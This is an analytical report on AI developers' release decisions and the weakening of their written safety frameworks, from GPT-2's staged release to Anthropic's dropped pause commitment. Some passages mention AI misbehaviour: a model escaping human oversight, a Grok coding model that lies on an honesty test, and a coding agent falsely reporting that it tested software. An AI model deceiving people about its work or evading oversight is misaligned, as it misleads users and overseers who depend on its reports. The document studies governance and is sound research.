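Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Suppose 100 people want to use AI for an attack, and a rival of the market leader releases a model with no safeguards. Sixty of them know about it and can run it. The other 40 know only the market leader's chatbot, which refuses to help them. If the market leader then drops its safeguards because attackers "already have" the rival's model, it is right about the 60 but gives useful help to the other 40.

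The argument is weaker for accidents, because accidents increase with the number of people exposed. If one chatbot encourages vulnerable users to harm themselves, a second chatbot that does the same endangers its own users too. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 per cent chance of escaping human oversight. A second such model would roughly double the chance that at least one escapes, and two escaped systems might make each other more dangerous.

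So the defence works best in the few cases where the dangerous ability is cheap, well known, easy to use and already beyond anyone's control. An old open-weight model that thousands of people run at home might qualify, but a rival's new model available only to selected customers would not.

### One defector or many small steps

Suppose the companies' assessments are accurate. Williams and colleagues argue that safety standards could still erode, either suddenly or gradually.

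A single company can cause a sudden fall by abandoning the standard. In a hypothetical example, three developers each score 8 for the strength of their safeguards, and then one drops to 3. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the other two may fall to just above 3. The requirement to stay more protective than the company that dropped keeps them from falling to its level or below, but it doesn't prevent them from weakening their safeguards.

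The standard may not recover afterwards. If the defector later restores its safeguards, the other companies lose their justification for having weakened theirs, but OpenAI's clause does not explicitly require OpenAI to restore its own. If the defector released an open-weight model, it cannot restore the safeguards, and the other companies can keep citing the copies in circulation as justification.

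Standards can also erode gradually without a defector. Each company makes a small reduction in safeguards that it can reasonably defend, and nobody adds up the reductions. Williams and colleagues compare this to the proverbial frog that doesn't notice the water heating. The two routes call for different precautions. A regulator could respond to a defector by requiring the missing safeguards, which would remove the other companies' excuse. To detect gradual erosion, it would have to monitor total risk across the industry, even when no single company had done anything alarming.

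Companies also have reasons not to follow a defector. Williams and colleagues mention that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that a company which removes a safeguard may face greater legal liability. The company can hardly call a harm unforeseeable after taking precautions against it. But these incentives will be weaker if customers can't tell which safeguards a company has removed.

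*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that some emerging AI safety practices may undermine established risk management. Competitor baselines are a plausible example. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

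### "Others already do it"

The moral objection to this reasoning is that another person's recklessness doesn't excuse one's own. If a virus laboratory is so careless that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, learning that a laboratory in another city is just as careless doesn't give its director permission to continue.

A defender of marginal risk can agree. Two such laboratories create nearly twice the danger of one, so her laboratory's marginal risk is almost as high as if it were the only one. She would be wrong to subtract the other laboratory's risk from her own, because closing her laboratory would remove nearly all of the risk it creates. The same is true of AI developers whose risks are small and independent. If each of five developers has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.9 per cent. If one developer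 stops, that chance falls to about 3.9 per cent, so each adds almost as much risk as it would alone.

The objection is much stronger when the disaster is likely anyway, because each developer appears less responsible as the industry's total risk rises. If each of the five developers independently has a 50 per cent chance of causing the same catastrophe, the combined chance is about 97 per cent. It falls only to 94 per cent if one developer stops, so each can truthfully claim to add just three percentage points. Those five contributions total about 16 points, so nobody takes responsibility for most of the risk.

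Courts have faced this problem. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a man works in five asbestos mines whose owners fail to protect him, and exposure in any two would be enough to cause his cancer. Each owner can argue that he would have become ill even if he had never worked in their mine. Some courts would still hold every owner liable.

Developers can reply that a mine owner could at least have protected his own workers for part of their careers, whereas a single developer that stops may achieve nothing. Stopping might even do harm if the developer gave up useful products, safety research and influence over regulation while its rivals carried on. Anthropic defends its policy partly on these grounds. This reply is serious because refusing to take part in a disaster does little for the victims if it happens anyway.

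The argument from marginal risk, however, depends on other developers being impossible to stop. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Open-weight models already in circulation do pose unavoidable risks, but a law or an agreement could still delay a competitor's next model. If five companies each treat the other four as unavoidable, they may together create a danger that an agreement among them would have prevented.

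Anthropic's duty to press for regulation partly addresses this, since a company that says it would prefer a common rule should at least ask for one. But asking is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a product. A more convincing commitment would be to name in advance the safeguards it will adopt as soon as its main competitors do. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction with commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are meeting its industry-wide recommendations.

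### Hip implants and the European code

American medical device law shows how a chain of comparisons can go wrong even when a regulator checks each one. Since 1976, companies have been able to sell many moderate-risk devices by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed device, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and be as safe and effective. It can use different technology if that raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. Most devices that take this route need no new clinical trial, and the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device.

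DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball moving in a metal cup, came to market this way. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced it back through dozens of earlier devices over several decades. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010, after British records showed that about one in eight had needed replacing within five years. In 2016, the FDA stopped allowing this route for metal-on-metal total hip replacements and required their makers to submit direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

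The rules of this system did not allow risk to accumulate as it did in the ten-release example, because each device had to be as safe as its predicate. But regulators judged equivalence largely from designs and laboratory tests, which can miss a small increase in danger. These missed increases can add up along a chain of devices, and combining features from different predicates can create a problem that none of them had.

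AI comparisons have the same weakness with fewer protections. The FDA can refuse a comparison or demand more evidence, whereas AI developers mostly judge their own comparisons. A device that the FDA has removed from the market cannot serve as a predicate, but a maker's voluntary recall does not by itself disqualify a device, so some bad precedents remain usable. Likewise, an accurate post-AI baseline has to include an open-weight model even if its developer regrets releasing it.

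The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a provision that resembles substantial equivalence. A developer can skip some checks, such as evaluation by independent outsiders, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The developer must know the reference model well, as it does its own models, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant tests of dangerous abilities, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause serious harm.

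This is stricter than a competitor clause. It reduces how much checking a developer must do but doesn't weaken the safeguards, and a developer can't benefit from a rival's recklessness because a model with unacceptable risks can't serve as the reference. If each of ten successive models adds no risk over the one before, the tenth is also no riskier than the original reference. Elsewhere the code is more permissive. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing developers to compare themselves with open models when deciding how well to protect a model from theft, but find it unclear whether the code allows the same comparison for other safeguards.

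The "similarly safe or safer" provision is most useful for minor updates and smaller versions of a model that someone has already examined thoroughly. It is only as reliable as the tests used for the comparison. If those tests miss a new ability, the model will look equivalent and reach the market with less outside scrutiny, just as a new hip design could pass as a familiar one.

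## Did early risky AI releases change what developers released later?

OpenAI was already comparing new models with existing ones in 2019, when it released the language model GPT-2 in four stages. It considered the full model too dangerous to publish in February, but published it in November. The reasons for this release and later ones can show whether a developer changed its estimate of the risk (R), its baseline (B) or its tolerance (T). Companies seldom state all three, so the evidence often comes from leaked documents and explanations they gave after people complained.

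### GPT-2

GPT-2 could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse and spam. It called withholding the model an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build a copy, but hoped to give people time to discuss the implications first.

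OpenAI was trying to establish a stricter release norm than its field had, and many researchers thought it was being too cautious or only pretending to be cautious. According to IEEE Spectrum, some accused it of exaggerating the model's power for publicity and of breaking the norm that laboratories share their data, code and models. The digital rights group EFF criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

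| Release in 2019 | Size (millions of parameters) | OpenAI's main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 | Much weaker than the full model |
| May | 355 | Less risky than the full model, and many others could train something similar |
| August | 774 | No malicious use found, and several useful applications |
| November | 1,500 | Little more convincing than the August model, and no strong evidence of misuse |

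OpenAI lowered its estimate of the risk partly because of what it learned from monitoring for misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how the company monitored public forums where people had organised disinformation and abuse before. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse, and the people talking about it showed little technical understanding. They concluded that less skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than they had thought, but acknowledged that they could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals nearly as well.

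Some of the evidence should have raised the estimate of risk. In August, OpenAI reported research in which 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. Software for detecting machine-written text was right at most about 95 per cent of the time, but OpenAI thought a working system might need to be right 99.9 per cent of the time. In the post announcing the release of the third model, the company wrote that the research on readers had made it more cautious about releasing language models in general.

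People outside OpenAI also built similar models. By August, the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. A student in Munich had planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI had contributed to this by describing the model and releasing a smaller version, which Solaiman and colleagues gave as the reason secrecy was no longer a valid strategy.

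Before releasing the full model, OpenAI compared it with its previous release, the August model. In tests at Cornell University, readers gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August model and 6.07 for the May model. OpenAI wrote that the small increase since August made it more inclined to release the full model. The increase was 0.19 points since August but 0.84 since May, so the August release had made the last step look small. OpenAI wasn't being dishonest, since anyone could download the August model by then, but moving the baseline with each release lets risk build up in small steps.

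Nothing in this record shows that OpenAI became willing to accept more harm. The lower risk estimate and the higher baseline are enough to explain its decision. But OpenAI never said how much misuse it would have accepted, so a rise in tolerance would be hard to detect.

The staged release of GPT-2 set a cautious precedent. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes two views of it. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had achieved little because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might offer future projects an alternative. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, argued that withholding the model mostly slowed research on countermeasures. Other laboratories soon released their own models in stages. AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator and pointed out that it was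 the same size as the public versions of GPT-2 and a rival model, so even a cautious release had given it a baseline.

Solaiman surveyed releases between 2018 and 2022 and found that developers restricted language models more often after GPT-2, and that large companies tended to keep their most powerful models closed. This counts against the idea that tolerating one risky release simply leads developers to release the next more freely. But it is weak evidence that developers became more concerned about safety, because a company can also restrict a model to protect its business.

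The forum post *Staged release* observes that the term has also become vaguer now that people mostly access new models through a developer's servers. It once meant publishing a weaker version first and looking for problems before publishing the full one. It can now also mean starting with fewer users or features, so a developer could say it had staged a release without having studied anything between the stages.

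### ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, large companies had learned to fear embarrassing AI releases. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch, after users got it to post racist messages. Google judged its chatbot Meena too risky to release in 2020. In November 2022, Meta withdrew Galactica, a tool for summarising science, after three days of criticism.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of the same month. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave false but plausible answers, showed bias or followed harmful instructions, and that its filter would miss some unsafe content. It justified the launch by saying that lessons from earlier models had helped it reduce harmful and untruthful answers, and that public use would reveal problems it did not yet know about.

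OpenAI does not seem to have expected many users when it launched ChatGPT. Willison (2023) quotes an account, published a year later, in which many employees did not notice the launch, including some who worked on safety. Others bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days and an estimated 100 million a month by the following spring. OpenAI might have judged the harm per user correctly and still have greatly underestimated the total harm.

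OpenAI does not seem to have lowered its standards for every model. When it launched ChatGPT with little fanfare, it was holding back GPT-4, a more powerful model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the company kept testing it and improving its safeguards until its release in March 2023.

### How rivals responded

OpenAI's rivals changed their plans within weeks of ChatGPT's release. *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023) drew on interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta. It reported that Meta staff were circulating memos calling for faster approval of AI products. Google had declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms. One Google employee thought the public gave OpenAI more latitude because it was new and had "fewer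 sins to pay for".

Google's plans are unusually direct evidence of a higher tolerance for risk. The Deccan Herald described an internal presentation in which accuracy and safety remained priorities for a planned search chatbot, but Google set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them. According to the presentation, Google would also "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take. ChatGPT had been public for less than two months, hardly long enough for Google to have discovered that chatbots were safer than it had thought.

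Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's ethics team until the company fired her, offered another explanation. She thought Google had been slow because it had no strong business reason to risk its reputation, and that people who warned about harms had never had much power there. If she is right, Google was cautious because it had little to lose by waiting, and ChatGPT changed that rather than weakening a strong safety norm.

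Microsoft is a poor example of a company following ChatGPT, although it launched its Bing chatbot about two months later. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a *New York Times* article republished by Communications Today, reports that Microsoft ethicists and other staff began warning internally around May 2022 that the planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Microsoft's chief executive decided that summer that the technology was ready, and in October the company moved most members of one of its largest ethics teams to other groups. ChatGPT may have hurried the launch but cannot have caused these earlier decisions. Microsoft responded that it had limited the initial release and built filters, and that six years of work on responsible AI allowed it to move quickly.

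The problems that followed differed somewhat from those staff had warned about. GeekWire reported that a conversation with Bing disturbed Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, so much that he could not sleep. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week, that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into an unsuitable tone. The company had not fully foreseen that people would talk to a search engine for entertainment. Microsoft therefore learned something from public use, but little about the slower harms its staff had described, such as a decline in critical thinking.

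Bing's problems did not deter Google, which opened its own chatbot, Bard, to some users about six weeks after Bing's launch. Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard* reports that almost 7,000 people saw an internal message against launching Bard. In March, two reviewers recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process told the *New York Times* that Jen Gennai, who directed the reviewers' group, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. She replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks. She also said the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to launch because Bard was an experiment.

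Google refused to release Meena in 2020 but released Bard, a similar product, in 2023 over its own reviewers' objections. Part of the change may have been justified, because Google limited Bard's launch and added guardrails and disclaimers. But the company's top lawyer had told executives that releasing AI was now the priority. Google may well have both lowered its estimate of the risk and become willing to accept more of it.

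An earlier case at Meta suggests that rivals became less cautious after ChatGPT more because it was popular than because people had accepted its faults. In August 2022, Meta defended its chatbot BlenderBot and left it online after it made racist comments. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later said it was boring because it had been "made safe". Although Meta had tolerated BlenderBot's faults, it withdrew Galactica three months later. After the release of ChatGPT, which was flawed but very popular, Meta employees were pressing for faster approval. Competition explains these events better than growing tolerance of faults does, but the products differed in many ways, so the evidence is only suggestive.

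### When developers depart from their own rules

By 2025 the largest developers had published safety frameworks, which made it easier to compare a release with the standard its developer claimed to follow, and several disputes followed. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, describes four companies. The Midas Project is a watchdog that tracks such cases. Because it looks for violations, its list can't show how often companies keep their rules.

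The clearest breach involves xAI, the developer of the Grok models. In August 2025, it published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for writing code. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on its own. For example, a coding agent that falsely reports that it has tested a program could lead a company to install faulty software.

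A week is too short for a run of harmless releases to have made xAI complacent about its new limit. Either the limit never described the risk that xAI was willing to accept, or xAI always meant to exempt coding models and didn't write this down. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just within the limit. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison makes sense only if it measures dishonesty. The limit may have led xAI to make the model more honest, or merely to bring one test score below 50.

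OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and rated it "High" for cybersecurity, a first for one of its models. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently over long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

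OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to measure this kind of independence. Under its interpretation of the rule, the safeguards depended on an ability it could not reliably detect, so a model could have the ability without triggering them. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had always interpreted the rule this way, but internal guidance written before anyone knew the model's rating would help settle the question.

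Google's disputes were about documentation. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 before publishing a model card, explaining that the release was experimental. The card later showed that the model had passed Google's early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, according to *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025). Google thought a revised version might reach the more serious critical level within months, and had accelerated its work on safeguards.

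Google called Bard an experiment, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "research preview". Such a label can be accurate if the release has fewer users or closer monitoring. But calling a model experimental does not make it less useful to attackers. If a developer can use the label to release a model first and document it later, the release norm has loosened even though the written rules have not changed.

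In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, which would mean that Google had publicly relied on an old risk estimate for a new system.

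None of these explanations includes another company's breach as a reason. xAI's release came six months before the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think, but nothing suggests it influenced OpenAI or Google. Each company interpreted its own rule when a strict reading would have been against its interests.

The prospect of a slowdown can also influence a developer's risk estimate. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said that the framework created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because finding one could force the company to slow down. He did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

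### Restricted releases in 2026

Developers also became stricter about some releases in 2026. OpenAI withheld GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions at its September release, and it limited GPT-6 Cyber to a few customers in November. These restrictions, the year's training pauses, and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers' tolerance for risk only rises.

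One change since 2019 is in which dangers make developers hesitate to release a model. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it could write a convincing news article, an ability that would hardly delay a release today. Developers may hesitate less partly because the mass disinformation feared from GPT-2 did not occur. But the monitoring in 2019 covered a much weaker model that few people could operate, so it is poor evidence about a fluent chatbot with 100 million users. People may simply have stopped seeing fake text as a reason to withhold a model.

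Astra's release looks more like a result of safeguards than of familiarity, because OpenAI withheld the cyber functions from the public. It would have had less reason to do that if it had merely grown used to the danger. The safeguards might still be inadequate, and OpenAI assessed them itself.

The wider release of GPT-5.6 Cyber on the same day as GPT-6 Cyber is harder to interpret. As with the last stage of GPT-2's release, OpenAI could have based its decision on what it learned from the model's limited use or on a comparison with a riskier model.

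Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview before releasing the related Fable 5 to the public, which raises a similar question about whether better safeguards or familiarity made the difference. If it was the safeguards, Anthropic should be able to show that testers found Fable 5 much harder to misuse, and it should still have refused to release the same model without them. The unprotected model would also have become acceptable if familiarity explains the change. Fable 5's later suspension shows that access to a hosted model can be withdrawn, but not why Anthropic thought the model was fit to release.

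### Telling the causes apart

Developers can move from caution to wide release for several reasons. Competition gives them more to lose by waiting. More capable models offer larger benefits, which may justify more risk. Developers also gain experience with misuse and safeguards. Any of these could explain the move from Meena to Bard, even if nobody had become more comfortable with danger. However, these explanations lead to different predictions.

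| Explanation | When standards should loosen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | After a rival's product succeeds, even if that product is safe | Standards loosen with no rival nearby |
| Rising capability | When a model becomes more useful, whatever came before it | Standards loosen for models that are no more useful |
| Experience | Only for harms that someone has monitored | Standards loosen just as much for unmonitored harms |
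| Familiarity | After repeated acceptance, with or without monitoring or rivals | Standards stay the same until new safety evidence arrives |

To help distinguish learning from competition, Google could ask a large group of safety reviewers from several companies to reassess the file on its chatbot Meena, with the name and dates removed. The reviewers would be randomly split into three groups. The first would see only the evidence available in 2020, the second would also see what researchers have since learned about harm from chatbots, and the third would instead be told that a rival had just launched a popular chatbot. If only the second group approved Meena, that would point to learning, while if only the third did, competition would be the better explanation.

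If today's reviewers saw only the 2020 evidence and approved the release that Google refused, that would suggest that tolerance for risk has risen since then. It would not prove this, because what reviewers now know about chatbots could also affect their decision. To reduce this problem, a developer would have to start now and give its reviewers the same sealed test case every year.

Outsiders could instead compare how one company's safety requirements change for two different dangers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer requires its safeguards against misuse for hacking and for biological weapons to each withstand 100 hours of attack by expert testers. A rival then releases a model that is good at hacking but refuses biological questions, and nobody stops the release. A year later, the developer requires only 60 hours for hacking and 90 for biology. General commercial pressure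 could explain a 10-hour fall in both requirements, but the hacking requirement fell by a further 30 hours, and the rival's release is a plausible cause of that.

Even then, the developer might have relaxed because it had grown used to hacking tools, because the rival had raised the baseline, or because customers now wanted such a tool. Researchers would need several such cases, some where investigators had monitored the rival's model for misuse and some where nobody had. Developers learning from experience would relax mainly in the monitored cases.

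## Are developers' written safety commitments weakening, and is that learning or drift?

Outsiders can compare the old and new versions of a developer's safety framework, but they can seldom compare the reasoning behind its releases. In September 2026, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared frameworks commitment by commitment and found that developers had weakened, removed or relocated 75 per cent of the existing commitments they had changed in substance. This is good evidence that the written commitments have weakened, but not that the developers lacked a sound reason for weakening them.

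### Counting the changes

Twelve developers had published a framework, and seven of them had issued at least two versions. Zhu traced twelve revisions and recorded 710 commitments. A commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, whether firmly ("must") or loosely ("may"). The method had four steps:

1. Find each commitment in the older version and its counterpart, if any, in the newer one. Then look for new commitments.
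2. Decide whether the change is material. A material change alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result.
3. Classify the commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, added or relocated. A relocated commitment survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations.
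4. Read the company's own account of the revision, and ask whether it would tell a reader that this commitment had changed in this direction.

For example, Microsoft had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, which Zhu classed as a weakening. Microsoft described the change only as "adjusting the update cadence" in its list of changes, so Zhu counted it as partially announced.

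The table adds up Zhu's results for each developer. "Loosened" covers commitments that a company weakened, removed or relocated.

| Developer | Revisions traced | Existing commitments changed | Of these, loosened | Commitments added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 117 | 103 (88%) | 48 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 32 | 30 (94%) | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 39 | 23 (59%) | 19 |
| Meta | 1 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 57 |
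| Microsoft | 1 | 13 | 9 (69%) | 8 |
| Naver | 1 | 15 | 11 (73%) | 9 |
| xAI | 4 | 66 | 43 (65%) | 22 |
| Total | 12 | 306 | 230 (75%) | 173 |

Three of the twelve revisions loosened no more than half of the commitments they changed: Meta's, Google DeepMind's of April 2026 (6 of 16) and xAI's of December 2025 (1 of 4).

The 75 per cent figure covers only the commitments that changed. The older versions contained 536 commitments, of which developers loosened about 43 per cent, strengthened about 14 per cent and left the rest materially the same. They also added 173 commitments. If every addition made a framework stricter, tightenings would outnumber loosenings by 249 to 230. But some additions require very little, because a new sentence about what a company "may" do also counts as an addition.

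The count also gives every commitment equal weight, so dropping a promise to stop training counts the same as holding a meeting less often. Zhu classed a commitment as weakened when a change made it stricter in one way and looser in another. Without these 54 mixed cases, the loosened share falls to 70 per cent, still a large majority.

### What the companies told their readers

Eight of the revisions came with some account of what had changed, but xAI published none for its four. Zhu found that these accounts did not fully identify 64 per cent of the material changes in the eight revisions. For 34 per cent, the company named the general area but not the change or its direction. For the other 30 per cent, it gave no hint of the change.

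Google DeepMind, for example, was vague about a change to its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It removed the figure "2x" from the threshold while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Meta was more open, stating in its list of changes that a "High" rating now meant "Deploy with mitigations" instead of "Do not release".

Companies failed to fully identify 70 per cent of the weakenings but only 52 per cent of the strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures are nearly equal, at 33 and 30 per cent. Companies therefore mentioned most weakenings in some way, but often did not make clear that a promise had become weaker.

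Zhu considers two explanations for why developers' lists of changes omit weakenings more often than other changes. Structural secrecy, Vaughan's idea that an organisation's divisions keep its members from seeing the whole, could explain why a list is incomplete, but not why it omits weakenings more often. The pattern better fits sociologists' finding that organisations advertise the formal safeguards they add and say less about what they relax. Zhu doesn't infer an intention to hide anything, since the staff who write these accounts may simply be keen on the new measures.

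Zhu proposes a legal duty to list every material change and its direction. California's duty to justify revisions took effect in January 2026, but companies failed to fully identify 60 per cent of changes before that date and 67 per cent after it. This difference means little because it is based on only three revisions before and five after.

### Who checked the coding

Language models did much of the coding and all of the independent checks. An AI agent from Anthropic's Claude family helped with the first round. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked 45 of the others. Claude models repeated the coding three times and re-coded the 249 disputed entries without seeing the earlier decisions. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. No other person coded anything independently, and Zhu had written the rules and held the hypothesis.

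The finding that most changes were loosenings seems fairly secure. In the sample of fifty, the two models classified 77 and 78 per cent of changes as loosenings, compared with 85 per cent under Zhu's coding. The finding on whether companies announced the changes is weaker. The two models' agreement with Zhu's decisions was only about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually require 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. During the checks, the share of changes that companies gave no hint of fell from 53 to 30 per cent, mostly because Zhu reclassified changes as partially announced.

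Models from the same family may share misreadings, and their maker wrote one of the frameworks under study. Zhu has released the materials so others can repeat the coding.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

The best-known commitment to disappear was Anthropic's promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out levels of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

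Anthropic had begun to soften this promise well before 2026. Under the October 2024 version, if a model needed third-level (ASL-3) safeguards that weren't ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and could use quicker or simpler measures if they gave the same assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still promised to pause training if a new model matched one that required ASL-3 security and that security was not yet in place.

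Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise. In its place, Anthropic promised to delay in two situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has, or will soon have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
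- **Every competitor is careful.** It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. It will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

This leaves out the situation in which a close rival has weaker safeguards. Anthropic can still pause then, but it no longer promises to. A promise would have made the most difference in that situation, because that is when Anthropic would lose the most business by pausing.

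Version 3.0 also added duties. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It must also publish a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. Outsiders must review the risk report if it covers a model as capable as the one described above and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Zhu counted 56 commitments loosened in this revision, 4 strengthened and 26 added.

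### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement besides the collective-action argument that a careful company which stops alone may only let careless ones set the pace. First, capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, no company could meet the requirements for later models by itself. For example, the research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting a model's weights as "currently not possible".

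Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more emphasis on rivals. He told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone unless regulators acted.

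Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gave a different main reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He described the change as learning from design flaws. He thought the policy had worked well when a goal was ambitious but achievable. For example, it had pushed many departments to cooperate on making models harder to misuse for biological weapons, which he doubted they would otherwise have managed. But later goals, such as protecting weights from state-backed thieves, were so far out of reach that staff could only gamble on unlikely solutions or hope not to need them soon. He also worried that the attention to weights had drawn effort away from ordinary security.

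Karnofsky's evidence about how safeguards get built supports replacing impossible targets with achievable ones, so that part of the revision looks like learning by the definition used here. But none of the reasons given shows that the models are less dangerous than Anthropic had thought. If the company can't make a future model safe enough, its old tolerance for risk (T) would require it to stop, but the new policy lets it continue. Anthropic accepts this on the grounds that rivals would continue anyway. That is drift as defined earlier, though it could still be the right decision if stopping alone would achieve nothing.

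Critics thought Anthropic had abandoned the promise just as it began to matter. Enterprise AI World quotes *TIME* as saying that Anthropic's leaders had for years presented the promise as proof that they would withstand market pressure. Futurism compared the change with OpenAI's retreat from its founding principles. A commenter on Karnofsky's post had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments. The commenter was more saddened that Karnofsky seemed to be shirking responsibility over government regulation, as the commenter thought Amodei had been doing for some time.

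Karnofsky replies that the policy had always allowed revision and included exceptions in case rivals were careless, although he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it was stricter. He wants readers to judge each revision on its merits and not presume that loosening is bad. But outsiders often can't judge the merits, because the company has most of the evidence and gains from a looser rule. Some presumption against loosening therefore seems reasonable, provided that good evidence can overcome it.

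Anthropic could still pause after dropping the promise. Fortune (2026) reported that Kaplan and Anthropic's chief executive signed a letter calling for a mechanism that could slow AI development if needed. Anthropic and OpenAI then paused some training, which some people in the industry attributed to the letter. Karnofsky had allowed that a pause might be right in circumstances he couldn't specify in advance, but the old promise had given outsiders a way to tell when a pause was due.

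### Testing for learning and drift

Barkett and colleagues suggest using the timing of policy revisions to distinguish learning from drift. Policies should change after new safety information if developers are learning, and after competitive events, such as a rival's launch, if they are drifting. Barkett and colleagues also predict that under drift, procedural language will become more permissive and exceptions for competitors more entrenched, while under learning, developers will qualify or strengthen their capability thresholds.

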